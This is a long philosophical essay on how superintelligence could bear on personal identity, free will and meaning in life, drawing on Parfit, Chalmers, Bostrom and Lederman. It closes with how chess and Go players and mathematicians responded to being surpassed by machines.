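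People who believe in souls can say that the woman's soul went to Lisbon, to Oslo or to neither. This fits the common feeling that "Will it be me?" must have an answer, and Parfit admits that he can't disprove the belief behind that feeling. But each woman would insist that she had the soul, and no test could show which was right. If souls can separate from memories and character, another soul might have replaced yours last night without you or anyone else noticing. It is hard to see why a person should care so much about keeping a soul if she couldn't tell that she had lost it.

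Philosophers remain divided about personal identity. In a 2020 survey reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023), 43.7% accepted or leaned toward a psychological view, 19.1% a biological view, and 14.9% the view that identity is some further fact. Of the thousand or so who answered a question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, 27.5% thought the person would survive and 54.2% thought the person would die. Opinion was much more evenly split on a teletransporter that would rebuild the body from new matter, with 35.2% for survival and 40.1% for death. The difference suggests that some philosophers object more to the computer than to the copying, perhaps because they doubt that an upload would be conscious.

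### Whether to step into the scanner

Marcus Hutter, a researcher known for his mathematical theory of intelligence, says in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that he is confident that both slow and fast uploading preserve identity and consciousness. He refers readers to Chalmers for the arguments, but Chalmers is less sure. Chalmers would happily choose gradual uploading over an increasingly slow biological life. He would hesitate before destructive uploading, although he is instinctively inclined to think he would survive it.

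Hutter also expects people to value individual lives less once minds can be copied. A woman with a backup from yesterday might try a dangerous sport, knowing that if she dies she will lose only one day. He thinks people may come to accept deleting a mind when copies are available, much as they now accept deleting software.

How hard it is to replace someone doesn't determine how much her life is worth to her. A backup made the day before a woman died would know nothing of her last day. If she had made up with her brother that afternoon, nobody would remember it from her side. A longer gap would make the loss larger, and two copies who had lived apart for ten years would each have a life of her own to lose.

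The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks uploading might be fatal. In an extract in Nautilus from her book *Artificial You* (2019), she criticizes *patternism*, the view that a person is the pattern of information processing in their brain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who holds a view of this kind, compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks, which lasts even though the water keeps changing.

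Schneider replies with the story of Jake Sullivan, from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake has an inoperable brain tumour, and he pays a company to copy his mind into an android. After the scan he finds that he is still in his old body and still dying, while the android will live the life he was looking forward to. According to patternism both of them are Jake, because they have the same pattern, but they are obviously two individuals. Schneider concludes that having the right pattern isn't enough. A person may also have to follow a continuous path through space and time, as the Jake in the old body does and the android does not.

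The story is a good objection to the claim that anyone with Jake's pattern is Jake. It doesn't refute Parfit, who agrees that copies are not identical to the original. Requiring a person to follow a continuous path also doesn't rule out every kind of uploading, though Schneider says it does. If surgeons replaced Dave's neurons one by one inside his skull, he would still follow a continuous path from his bed to the operating theatre and back. Her objection is strongest against scanning and copying, the kind of uploading Chalmers is least sure about.

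These doubts matter because destructive uploading cannot be undone. In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar compares the choice to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is prudent because so much is at stake. A healthy woman who uploads herself might gain a longer and faster life, but if she is wrong that the upload will be conscious, she dies. By the time uploading is possible, medicine may also offer her a long life without that risk. Agar's caution is sensible for someone healthy but less helpful to someone in Jake's position, who has little left to lose.

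### A machine that foretells 999 of 1,000 choices

A superintelligence might threaten someone's sense of herself without touching her brain. Suppose a machine predicts a thousand of the choices a woman will make over a year, from what she eats for lunch to whether she takes a job in another city, and seals the predictions in envelopes. At the end of the year she opens them and finds that 999 were right.

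A person may feel that her choices were not really hers if 999 out of 1,000 of them were correctly predicted. But her friends could already have predicted many of them. They would have expected her to return a wallet she found on a train, and she would be insulted if they had expected her to keep it. If only unpredictable choices were her own, the only one that belonged to her would be the one the prediction missed, which might be turning left instead of right on her way home one evening, for no reason she can remember.

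According to *compatibilism*, a choice can be free even if earlier events caused it. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey, 59.2% of philosophers accepted or leaned toward this view. Many compatibilists hold that a choice is someone's own if it comes from her values and reasoning, and if she would have chosen differently given good reasons to do so. The woman turned down the job because her father was ill, and she would have taken it if he had been well. The machine's prediction was based on how much she cared about him. Her caring therefore explains both the choice and the prediction, and the paper in the envelope did not cause her choice.

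Libertarians about free will, who gave 18.8% of the answers, think that a free choice cannot be the inevitable result of earlier events. The machine's success might alarm them, but 999 correct predictions don't prove that any choice was inevitable. If her choices were inevitable, a libertarian should say that she was never free, whether or not anyone had built the machine.

If the machine tells her its prediction, she could defy it by ordering soup because it predicted fish. Or she could stop deciding for herself. If she asks the machine whether she would take the job and follows its answer, she may end up in the same city she would have chosen herself, but she won't have spent three weeks thinking about her father and finding out how much he matters to her. The writer Kaj Sotala, in *Technology will destroy human nature*, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom on people who hand over more and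 more of their thinking in this way, including decisions about their personal lives, to programs that scan their goals.

Sotala also mentions another blogger's worry that someone who always knew the best way to get what she wanted, and had the willpower to do it, would no longer feel free, because only one action would ever be reasonable. He seems right not to be much concerned about this. A father who sees his daughter run toward a busy road has only one reasonable option, but pulling her back is still his own action.

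### When prediction becomes manipulation

Prediction is more dangerous when someone uses it to change what a person does. Suppose a recruiter's machine predicts that a woman will refuse a job if he calls in the morning, but accept it if he calls late at night after she has quarrelled with her sister. He waits for a quarrel and calls that night. She accepts because she wants to get away. That wish is her own, but the recruiter chose the mood that would decide her answer.

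People often influence one another, and a friend who urges someone to take a job may also have guessed which argument will persuade her. One useful test is whether the influence would still work if she knew about it. She could learn exactly why her friend mentioned the salary and still think it a good reason, but if she learned why the recruiter had called at eleven at night, she would probably want to reconsider.

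The test can fail, because someone who manipulated her thoroughly enough could also make her approve of being manipulated. The philosopher Derk Pereboom uses cases like this to attack compatibilism itself. He imagines neuroscientists who control a man's reasoning so that he decides to kill someone for selfish reasons. The man does not seem responsible. Compatibilists have to explain how he differs from an ordinary murderer whose genes and upbringing led him to reason in the same way.

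One difference between manipulators and ordinary causes is that manipulators adjust when they fail. If the woman had refused the recruiter at night, he could have tried again after her next bad day, and kept trying until she agreed. Her genes and upbringing can't respond to a refusal this way. This explains why manipulation takes away her control over a choice in a way that ordinary causes don't, though Pereboom could still say that nobody is ultimately responsible for anything. A superintelligence that could predict people well could also manipulate them easily, so their control over their choices would depend on its goals for them, or those of whoever controlled it.

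### Agar and Bostrom on becoming posthuman

People might also change themselves on purpose. In *Humanity's End*, Agar defines radical enhancement as improving important abilities far beyond what is now possible for humans. He argues that what is worth valuing can differ between species. In his view, human love and achievements have their value for beings with roughly human abilities, and a radically enhanced person might no longer value them much. She would then have lost what made her life worth living, even if she was delighted with what replaced it.

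Bostrom had described a way to avoid this two years earlier, in "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up" (2008). He calls someone *posthuman* if her healthy lifespan, intellect or emotional capacities greatly exceed the maximum any human can now reach without new technology. He thinks a person could become posthuman and still be herself if the change were gradual and she freely chose each step. He adds that she should keep her memories and many of her basic desires and relationships, and still be able to use her old abilities from time to time.

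Suppose Ruth, a forty-year-old cellist, has a treatment that stops her forgetting names. A few years later, another lets her learn a score in an evening. At sixty she has one that lets her follow thirty melodies at once, and then one that speeds up her thinking so much that her husband seems to take days to finish a sentence. By the age of 140 she composes works that no ordinary human could hear as music. She remembers her old string quartet as other people remember a toy they had when they were three. She was glad to have every treatment, and she pities the woman she used to be.

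Ruth probably survives in the numerical sense. Chalmers thinks that a person can survive even a complete change of cognitive architecture if the components change one at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at each stage. Hutter expects that as a brain's artificial additions grew, the biological part would eventually become unnecessary, but this too could happen gradually.

The forum post *Morally valuable post-human futures?* is more pessimistic. It treats personal identity as a matter of similarity to one's present self, and says that turning into Mike, a middle-aged farmer in Iowa, and losing every trace of one's old self would be almost as bad as death, even if Mike were happy. But similarity can't be all that matters. A stranger who shares Ruth's taste in music is more like her today than she will be at 140, yet if either the stranger or her older self had to have a toothache,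 Ruth would rather it were the stranger.

Ruth's practical identity is harder to defend. She agreed to every step, but agreement, unlike identity, isn't transitive. At forty she might have welcomed the first treatment but refused the whole series if someone had shown her how it would end. In a worse example from Sotala, a man having a bad day changes his brain to feel slightly better all the time. A little more happiness then seems reasonable, and he continues until he is permanently blissful and does almost nothing else. He too endorsed every step, so endorsement is not enough to show that a change was good for him.

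Bostrom can point out that children change just as much. A girl of six would be appalled to learn that she will one day give up her dolls, but nobody thinks she should stay six. Agar could reply that her parents have already grown up and can tell her that it is worth it. Ruth at forty has no such guide, because anyone who has completed the treatments has been changed by them and may praise the result for that reason.

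Bostrom's other conditions therefore matter more than the small steps. If Ruth could slow her thoughts for an evening, play Haydn with her friends and love it as she used to, she would have gained new abilities without losing the old attachment, and Agar's argument would have little force in her case. If she could only remember having loved it, he would be right about what she had lost. Nobody knows which is more likely. Adults can enjoy reading a picture book with a child, but rarely for long, and few read one alone. The example supports caution and keeping enhancement reversible, but not Agar's view that people should reject radical enhancement altogether.

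### Merged minds

Ruth remains a separate person, but Sotala imagines people connecting their brains directly, so that one person's thoughts pass into another's stream of consciousness. Large groups might join because they could coordinate much better than separate people. If they could also copy one another's memories, he writes, the concept of personal identity "might cease to have any meaning at all".

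Joining minds need not kill anyone. Parfit imagines dividing his mind during a maths exam, working on two calculations at once, then reuniting the halves and remembering both. Those halves are apart for only a few minutes, but in *Reasons and Persons* he considers two complete people who fuse into one. If one loves Wagner and always votes for the socialists, while the other hates Wagner and always votes for the conservatives, the resulting person may have no ear for music and no fixed party. Both of the original people would dislike that result, even though neither has simply died.

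A looser connection between minds would preserve more of each person's identity. Two people could share what they saw and heard and still have separate plans. Their identities would become unclear once nobody could tell whose plans were whose. If a man promised to visit his sister in hospital and then merged with nine thousand other people who all remembered making the promise, she might still get a visitor who remembered their childhood perfectly, but she would not know whether that visitor was her brother.

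## Meaning: what remains worth doing when machines do everything better

A woman in hospital wants her brother to visit, and a machine that told better jokes would not replace him. But if she needs an operation, she wants the best surgeon, and she may not care whether that is a person or a machine. After an intelligence explosion, how much people could still find worth doing would depend on how much of life is like the visit, where it matters who takes part.

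### Meaning, happiness and moral worth

Philosophers who discuss meaning *in* life are asking about something that one person's life can have more of than another's, not about the purpose of the human race. People miss it when they look back on ten years and wonder what the point was. It differs from happiness. A man who spends his retirement contentedly watching quiz shows may be happier than a nurse in a war zone, but few people would call his life more meaningful than hers. It also differs from moral worth. Paul Gauguin treated his family badly, leaving his wife and five children, but later going to Tahiti to paint may have given his life great meaning. And someone can keep every promise and harm nobody, yet feel that nothing she does matters much.

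The American philosopher Susan Wolf gave an influential account of meaning in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010). Lucas Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, quotes her formula that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness" and the person can do something about it or with it. This means a person has to love something worth loving and be actively involved with it. Wolf mentions a man who lives to copy out *War and Peace* by hand. He loves his project, but it isn't worth much. A doctor who saves lives but finds every patient tedious is doing something worthwhile without loving it.

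Subjectivists think a person's life is meaningful if they love what they do. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined that the gods who condemned Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill forever had also given him a passion for rolling stones. Taylor concluded that meaning comes from a person's own desires. Objectivists think a life is meaningful if what the person does is worthwhile, and some of them count only its consequences. On their view, a doctor who is bored by the work still has a very meaningful life.

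A superintelligence would threaten meaning more on some of these views than on others. The threat is small for subjectivists, as long as people go on loving what they do. It is greatest for objectivists who count only consequences, because machines would be responsible for most of the good ones. On Wolf's account, the threat depends largely on what counts as being involved with something valuable. She says people can create or protect it, but can also honour it or affirm it in some other way. People would therefore still have plenty to honour if machines created better things than they could.

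### The redundancy argument

Someone might argue that superintelligence would make life meaningless because a meaningful life requires achievement, and people achieve something only if their effort makes a difference. On this view, a superintelligence could produce any result better than a person could, so human effort would make no difference and nobody would achieve anything.

One problem with the argument is that a machine that *could* do something might not do it. A weak swimmer who pulls a child out of the sea has made a difference, even if a lifeguard asleep on the beach could have done it faster. Another problem is that the argument treats a result as the same no matter who produces it. How serious these problems are depends on the activity.

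Suppose a biochemist has spent fifteen years looking for a cure for motor neurone disease, and a machine could find one within a week. Her patients don't mind who finds it, and if she put off asking the machine, she would be prolonging their illness so that she could make the discovery herself. This undermines the value of finding the cure herself, but not the value of caring for her patients.

Climbing a mountain can remain worth doing even when a machine can reach the top more easily. A French pilot landed a helicopter on the summit of Everest in 2005, and people went on climbing it. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, which discusses a book by Nick Bostrom, points out that everyone regards the helicopter as cheating. A climber wants to reach the top by climbing, and no machine can do that for her. A machine could give her muscles that would take her up in half an hour, but she can refuse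 them without hurting anyone.

In his 2025 essay *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, Harvey Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, describes Bostrom's suggestion that loving parents might one day give up much of the work of raising a child. A machine could be better than a father at teaching his son to read, and it would never snap at the boy. If the father sometimes would, it might be selfish of him to insist on doing the teaching himself. Lederman isn't sure. He thinks that many of the needs involved are small, and that the value of helping each other might outweigh doing it less well. That seems right if the father burns the toast, but it would not excuse him for insisting on diagnosing his son's fever himself.

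Bostrom thinks relationships are among the likelier places for purpose to survive. In Johnathan Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), he imagines a robot that replaces a parent so perfectly that nobody notices. He says something of value might still be lost, because part of a relationship is caring about one particular person. This is a good reason for a father to go on raising his son, but it is a weaker reason for a couple to have a child, since they have no relationship with the child yet. A child's need for love would be a reason to prefer them as parents only if a machine could not love the child too.

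### The achievement gap

People can lose achievements to machines that are far from superintelligent. In 2021 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argued that automation is creating *achievement gaps*, in which work still produces valuable results but workers can take less credit for them.

Danaher and Nyholm assess an achievement by four things: how valuable the result is, how far it was due to the person rather than luck, how much effort or training it took, and whether the person acted voluntarily. A lottery winner has achieved little, because anyone could have bought the ticket. A warehouse worker who follows a route planned by software may walk fifteen miles a day, but she has no part in working out how to fill the orders quickly. They compare workers who maintain the machines to a touring musician's road crew, who are necessary for the concert but don't perform in it.

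Making the work harder would not close the gap. If the warehouse worker hopped along her route, she would work harder, but nobody would admire her for it. Danaher and Nyholm suggest other remedies, such as letting people add carvings to machine-made furniture or helping them find achievements outside work.

The theory has critics, including Scripter, and automation that reduces achievement in one job can increase it elsewhere. Three friends with good software, for example, may now make an animated film that once needed a studio. Whether automation reduces achievement overall therefore depends on how particular workplaces change. But such gains would become rarer if machines could also come up with a better film and make it without the friends.

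### Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that superintelligence goes well and that people reach a "post-instrumental" condition, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of redundancy, as Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains in a review of the same title. The first, *shallow redundancy*, is the loss of paid work. Bostrom thinks people could cope with it by developing a culture of leisure, with schools that prepare children for friendship, conversation, sport and the arts rather than for jobs.

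*Deep redundancy* would affect leisure too. Suppose a retired man runs to stay healthy and studies Italian to talk to his daughter-in-law's family. If tiny robots could exercise his muscles while he slept and a machine could edit Italian directly into his brain, he would have no reason to run or study unless he enjoyed it. This technology is a long way off, so for now people who want to understand something will still have to read and think about it. Bostrom told Bi that adding knowledge to a brain without disturbing what is already there seems to require a mature superintelligence.

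Bostrom responds with what he calls "five rings of defence" against futility (quoted in The Independent). He expects pleasure to survive, since machines could provide far more of it than people have now. People could also have richer experiences, perhaps with improved brains that noticed more in a painting or a theorem. They could pursue activities for their own sake, or adopt *artificial purposes*, which are goals nobody needs them to pursue, such as climbing Everest. Finally, people would get some purposes from their ties to others, which Bostrom calls *sociocultural entanglement*. For example, a man who wants to give his wife something he has made himself can't have a machine make it.

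Some of these sources might run low over a very long life. Bostrom allows that a person might lose interest in Shakespeare after a few decades of study. But in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he says that someone's 162,330th cup of tea, on his 200th birthday, may be as good as one he drank a century earlier.

It is easier to show that tea is pleasant than that such a life would have meaning. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be directed toward the good in a way that actually produces something of value. According to Hammerton, Bostrom accepts that lives in deep utopia would fail this test. But Bostrom asks why it would not be enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates the good things around her.

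Appreciation does seem worth something. A woman who listens to Bach for fifty years, and hears more in the music each year, has not wasted her time. But if her neighbour spent those years keeping a struggling choir going, many people would think the neighbour's life had more meaning. Bostrom's other reply is that pleasure and beauty could make up for any shortage of meaning. Hammerton objects that this requires some account of how to weigh one kind of value against another, which Bostrom doesn't provide. So Bostrom shows that a life without useful work could still contain a great deal of value, but not that it would be as good overall as a life with it.

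People who want to make a real difference may find the remaining purposes contrived. Astral Codex Ten discusses a scheme in which one person promises to be sad unless another climbs Everest. The climb would then prevent real unhappiness, but only because the first person created the problem. Rituals and remembrance are more convincing purposes, because a robot cannot fast on Yom Kippur for someone else, and only a grandmother's descendants can fulfill her hope that they will remember her.

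### Suits and life as a game

The philosopher Bernard Suits argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that people in utopia would spend their time playing games. He defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer who only wanted the ball in the hole could carry it there and drop it in. She accepts rules that forbid this because without them she could not play golf.

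This definition covers more than golf and chess. Lederman prefers the term "artificial projects" and includes the race to the South Pole between Roald Amundsen and Robert Falcon Scott. In Suits's utopia, where people can have anything instantly, even carpentry is a game. A man who builds a house there could get an identical one by asking, but he chooses the slower way because he wants to do the building.

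It can seem arbitrary to live by obstacles of our own making. One of Lederman's readers, Jason Polak, wrote that most people cannot find real meaning in life without objectives that go beyond games. Lederman replied that academics may be worse than others at finding meaning in hobbies, because they love their jobs. Suits raised a similar worry to Polak's near the end of his book, where the Grasshopper foresees that many people in utopia would not think life worth living if they believed they were only playing games, and would persuade themselves that their work was necessary.

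An arbitrary rule can still make a worthwhile activity possible. Nobody needs a sonnet to have fourteen lines, but the limit has helped poets write things they might not have written without it. Difficulty alone isn't enough, since walking upstairs on your hands is hard but rather pointless. The better games and projects require abilities that are good to have, such as judgement, patience or courage. Mountain climbing does this, which gives people a reason to climb even when they could take a helicopter to the top.

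Superintelligence might spoil some games in other ways. Astral Codex Ten imagines a computer that could use a weightlifter's genes and training to calculate exactly how much he would lift in two years. This might bore the spectators, but the lifter would still have to lift the weight. Danger is harder to preserve, because a climber who can always call for instant rescue from a crevasse no longer risks her life. Bostrom briefly suggests zones where rescue is unavailable. Astral Codex Ten asks what should happen when someone dying there changes her mind, and it is hard to imagine a decent society ignoring her.

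The main limitation of games is that nobody else needs the result. A firefighter who loses his job to machines and takes up the cello may develop skills as demanding as his old ones, and enjoy them more. But playing the cello doesn't replace carrying people out of burning houses.

### Lederman on what automation would take away

Lederman writes that he has been frozen about once a week since ChatGPT appeared by the thought that everyone will someday lose their job. He accepts that poverty and inequality are more urgent problems, but asks whether something irreplaceable would be lost even if machines met everybody's needs.

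Lederman begins with discovery, which his family taught him to admire. Scott reached the South Pole in January 1912, a month after Amundsen, and was devastated to find he was not the first. Machines might likewise get to every new idea before people do. Lederman says part of him would like discovery to be valuable in its own right, since that would justify his dread, but he has come to think it isn't. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think Fleming's life was any worse, because what mattered was the suffering he prevented.

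The example shows that Fleming's work was important for reasons other than being first, but if a machine had supplied penicillin in 1900, he would have had no infections left to cure.

Lederman therefore turns to service, meaning work that meets other people's significant needs. He thinks it is good in itself for the person who does it, so a world without such work would lose something. But he thinks something could make up for the loss. Most jobs, he argues, are worse than philosophers tend to remember. He tells the story of Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan who could not find a job that left him time for himself. Luo cycled to Tibet, took up a life of reading and doing as he pleased, and in 2021 wrote a post called "Lying Flat is Justice" that went viral. Lederman also asks what could be more narcissistic than regretting the end of other people's suffering because it "deprives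 you of the chance to be a hero".

That would be a fair criticism of someone who wanted the suffering to continue. But a nurse can be delighted that a disease has disappeared and still miss being needed on the ward. Lederman allows for this when he discusses grief. He describes Val Camonica, an Italian valley where his wife's family lives and where each village had its own words for chestnuts. Boiled chestnuts, for example, were *tetighe*, and those dried on a grate were *biline*. The young people no longer speak the dialects. Even the old people don't want to go back fifty years, when they could not be sure of a meal, but they have lost something it is reasonable to grieve. Lederman expects to feel much the same about work.

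Lederman is more troubled by the prospect of no longer feeling part of a common effort to advance knowledge, create art and improve the world. He says his own work is in a backwater of human thought, but he understands enough of what others are doing to feel part of that effort. He fears, as Douglas Hofstadter does, that in a world of superior minds he would not understand enough to feel this.

He weighs these losses against the love of family and friends, art better than any that people have made, and journeys to see Olympus Mons, a volcano on Mars more than twice as tall as Everest. People could still learn truths worth understanding, no matter who found them first. He thinks they would also keep one job that no machine could take, *self-fashioning*, which means making oneself a particular kind of person, with one's own kind of patience, humour and rage.

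Lederman concludes that such a world could be much better than ours overall. This is plausible, especially for the many people whose work is dull or painful. But nothing on his list would let people keep contributing to a common effort to advance knowledge. They might find a smaller version of that effort in a town orchestra or a local history society, where members understand one another's contributions. Lederman admits that the list does little to console him, since he was trained to produce knowledge and "not merely to acquire it".

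### Replies to Lederman

The philosopher Brian Leiter replied to part of Lederman's essay in *On dreading the AI future* (Leiter Reports, 2025). Lederman had written that the young Karl Marx would have considered the end of necessary work a catastrophe, because people realize their nature by producing what others need. Leiter answered that for Marx, work is free when people do it because they want to rather than to meet material needs. If machines did all the necessary labour, people could finally work freely. For Leiter, the real question is who will control the machines, and whether they will liberate everyone or only enrich the rich.

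Lederman responded with an 1844 passage in which Marx describes the enjoyment of knowing that one's work has satisfied another person's need. Leiter agreed that the idea is there, but said that it played no significant role in Marx's later thought and that he didn't find it very plausible. Whoever is right about Marx, a baker may love baking for its own sake and also be glad that people eat the bread. Leiter's free society would let the baker keep baking for its own sake, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone needed the bread.

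Scripter makes a different objection to the idea that people could simply find meaning elsewhere. He thinks meaning is "thick", in the sense that it builds up over a person's history. A man who has driven lorries long-distance for thirty years may consider the job part of who he is. If self-driving lorries replace him, he may have many excellent things to do, such as gardening or helping at a school, but he hasn't built his life around any of them. He can't always decide to love something new, and at fifty-eight he may not have time to grow into it. Work also has a special status in most rich countries at present, so losing a job can make people feel they have lost their place in society.

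This is a strong point about the people who would live through the change, and Lederman largely agrees with it. It doesn't show that their grandchildren would have worse lives, since the grandchildren would build their identities around something else. Scripter limits the argument to a transition period.

Some readers didn't share Lederman's dread. Hyman Rosen, retired for more than four years, said he went to films, played video games and didn't look for meaning in his life. He was happy with that, although people had told him he wouldn't be. His example is good evidence that people can be happy without work. It doesn't show whether they would be missing something, because a person can be happy without having a meaningful life.

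### Goods that depend on who does them

One reader, Sara, who had worked in an old people's home as a physics student, thought nothing could replace a human touch. Lederman asked in reply what would follow if machines did such work just as well and had feelings of their own. He shares Sara's sense that human contact is special but thinks it is surprisingly hard to say why.

Part of the answer may be that people often want a particular person more than they want a human being. The woman in hospital would not be satisfied if a stranger came instead of her brother. Similarly, if a machine had been her friend for forty years, she might want that particular machine. This doesn't explain why an old man might prefer a human nurse he has never met to a new machine. He may value being looked after by someone who will also grow old and die, and who knows roughly what it is like to face that.

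Other activities are harder to make redundant because who does them is part of the result. If a man has insulted his neighbour, a machine can write a better apology than he can, but it cannot apologize for him. It also cannot keep his promises to his children or mourn his mother for him. It can prove a theorem, but it can't understand the proof for him. Even if it edited the proof into his brain, he would be the one who understood it. A machine might also make him more patient overnight, and he might be glad of it, but he would not have changed his character himself.

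Paid work could survive for a related reason if customers wanted a human to do it. In his interview with Bi, Bostrom gives the examples of priests, prostitutes and politicians. The human role is less secure in these jobs than in apologies, because it depends on what customers happen to want. Those preferences can change, as they did when people stopped expecting an attendant to operate the lift.

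Relationships could also weaken without anyone being replaced. Friends show that they care largely through favours, such as driving each other to the airport, lending money and giving advice. If machines met all those needs, friends could still talk and enjoy each other's company, but they would have fewer chances to find out who would get up at four in the morning to help them. Similarly, a boy might prefer to tell a machine his troubles, even though no machine could be the particular man who has loved him since he was born.

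## What happened in chess, Go and mathematics

Chess players have lived for nearly thirty years with machines that can beat them, and Go players for ten. Mathematicians began to have the same experience in 2026. Many people in all three fields had built their lives around being good at something difficult, so their reactions are some of the best evidence of how being surpassed affects people.

### Chess after Deep Blue

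IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. Twenty years later, a program called AlphaZero taught itself in nine hours to play at a level no human has matched. Chris Kempes and David Krakauer point out in Nautilus that chess survived. They say more people play it now than ever before, the website Chess.com has passed 150 million members, and tournaments have grown.

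Chess.com had reached 100 million members in December 2022. These figures count accounts, and many people who open one play a few games and never come back. The website opened in 2007, so it has no figures from 1997 for comparison. Much of its growth came during the pandemic lockdowns and after Netflix released *The Queen's Gambit*, a drama about a chess prodigy, in October 2020. The figures are good evidence that unbeatable machines did not put people off chess, but weak evidence that the machines attracted them.

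Chess programs, or engines, have changed how people play. Grandmasters use them to search for opening moves their opponents won't expect. Amateurs can find out in seconds where they went wrong in a game, which once took a coach. Spectators who can't follow a grandmaster's reasoning can see who is winning from a bar beside the board. But top players now have to memorize long sequences of moves checked with engines. Some of them prefer Chess960, a version in which the pieces on the back row start in a random order, so that nobody can prepare openings in advance.

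Organizers also search players for hidden phones, because a phone can now beat the world champion. They wouldn't need to do this if people only wanted to see the best moves. Kempes and Krakauer make a similar point about running. A Bugatti Chiron could cover a marathon's distance in about 12 minutes, roughly ten times faster than the world record holder, but nobody thinks the car has beaten him.

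The mechanical watch is a less reassuring example. In 1969 Seiko introduced a quartz watch that kept far better time than any mechanical one, and the Swiss industry nearly disappeared. It recovered by selling intricate mechanical watches to people who admire the workmanship. But it had employed about 90,000 people in 1970 and little more than 30,000 by the mid-1980s. Someone who visits a Swiss workshop today meets the successors of the people who stayed. Chess statistics have the same weakness, because nobody counts the talented teenagers who quit when they realized that a phone would always be better.

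### Lee Sedol and the players who stayed

Lee Sedol of South Korea, who had won 18 international titles in Go, said publicly that he was retiring because of machines. Go is a board game with far more possible positions than chess. In March 2016 Lee lost by four games to one to AlphaGo, a program made by Google DeepMind. He retired in November 2019, aged 36, and told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player in the world, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He was also in a dispute with the Korean Go association, so AI may not have been his only reason.

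Few players had expected to be the best, but in other interviews Lee gave a reason that could apply to more of them. He said he had learned Go as an art in which two people create a work together, and that after AlphaGo he could no longer enjoy it. It is harder to think of a game as a work of art when a program can check every move for mistakes.

Most professionals kept playing, including Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost all three of his games against AlphaGo in 2017. In "Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty" (2023), Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim, Bas van Opheusden and Thomas Griffiths examined how professionals' play changed. They collected more than 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman Go program to estimate the player's chance of winning, and compared it with the chance after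 the program's preferred move. They also looked for where each game first departed from all earlier ones.

The quality of professional Go players' moves had changed little for decades, but it rose soon after AlphaGo's victory. Players made new moves more often, and those moves were more likely than before to be good. Shin and colleagues suggest that AI programs prompted players to abandon traditional strategies and explore new ones.

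A comparison of before and after can't rule out every other cause, although it is hard to think of anything else that would have changed Go so much at that time. A more serious problem is that a move would count as new the first time a professional played it, even if he had learned it from a program the night before. For generations, teachers told pupils not to invade a corner at the start of a game, but programs did, and professionals soon copied them. Some of the increase in novelty was therefore imitation, which can make players more alike. Shin Jin-seo, who became the world's leading player, got the nickname "Shintelligence" because his moves matched the programs' so often.

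In "How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?", Sukwoong Choi and colleagues studied the first 30 moves of 25,033 professional Go games. They found that players made fewer mistakes once they could train with AI, and that their worst mistakes became less serious. Younger players improved more than older ones.

Both studies measure how well people played, not whether they enjoyed it, and a player might make better moves every year while liking the game less. Go has had no boom like the one in chess. In Japan, the number of players had been falling for decades before AlphaGo, so neither the decline of Go nor the growth of chess seems to depend mainly on what machines can do.

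### The results of 2026

AI overtook people in parts of mathematics much more suddenly. OpenAI disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances in May, then announced on September 8 that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, so that the speed at some point becomes infinite, and the model proved that it can. Gamburd (2026) reports in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that about ten thousand AI agents took 88 hours to produce the proof, which filled 166 pages plus 616,000 lines of code for the proof-checking program Lean. When he wrote soon afterwards, nobody was known to have read all of it.

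OpenAI's October 6 release, which included the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, contained 377 new proofs, according to Respekt's *OpenAI právě podnikla kobercový nálet na matematiku*. About a third concern famous conjectures, another third are important within a particular field, and the rest are minor results or variations. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, was made with AI in November. In papers dated December 4, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar reported that the model constructed spaces that can be deformed continuously, but not smoothly, into an ordinary four-dimensional sphere.

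Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on a closely related problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. He called the episode a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, he accused OpenAI of seizing on the problem after hearing about his research, and of copying his unusual approach. OpenAI denied having had access to his work.

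### Answers and understanding

The comparison with Kasparov suggests that mathematicians should keep playing, as chess players did. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) calls this an unnecessary retreat, because mathematics was never a game of solving problems. It distinguishes proof in the logical sense, a series of steps that a machine can check, from proof as an explanation that lets people see why the theorem is true and use the ideas elsewhere. The two usually went together, because nobody could write a very complicated proof without understanding its main ideas.

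AI can now separate reaching a result from understanding how to get there. A driver who follows a satnav through a strange city reaches the station, but she may not be able to draw a map afterwards or find another way when a road is closed. De Toffoli and Duede think OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof leaves mathematicians in a similar position, at least for now.

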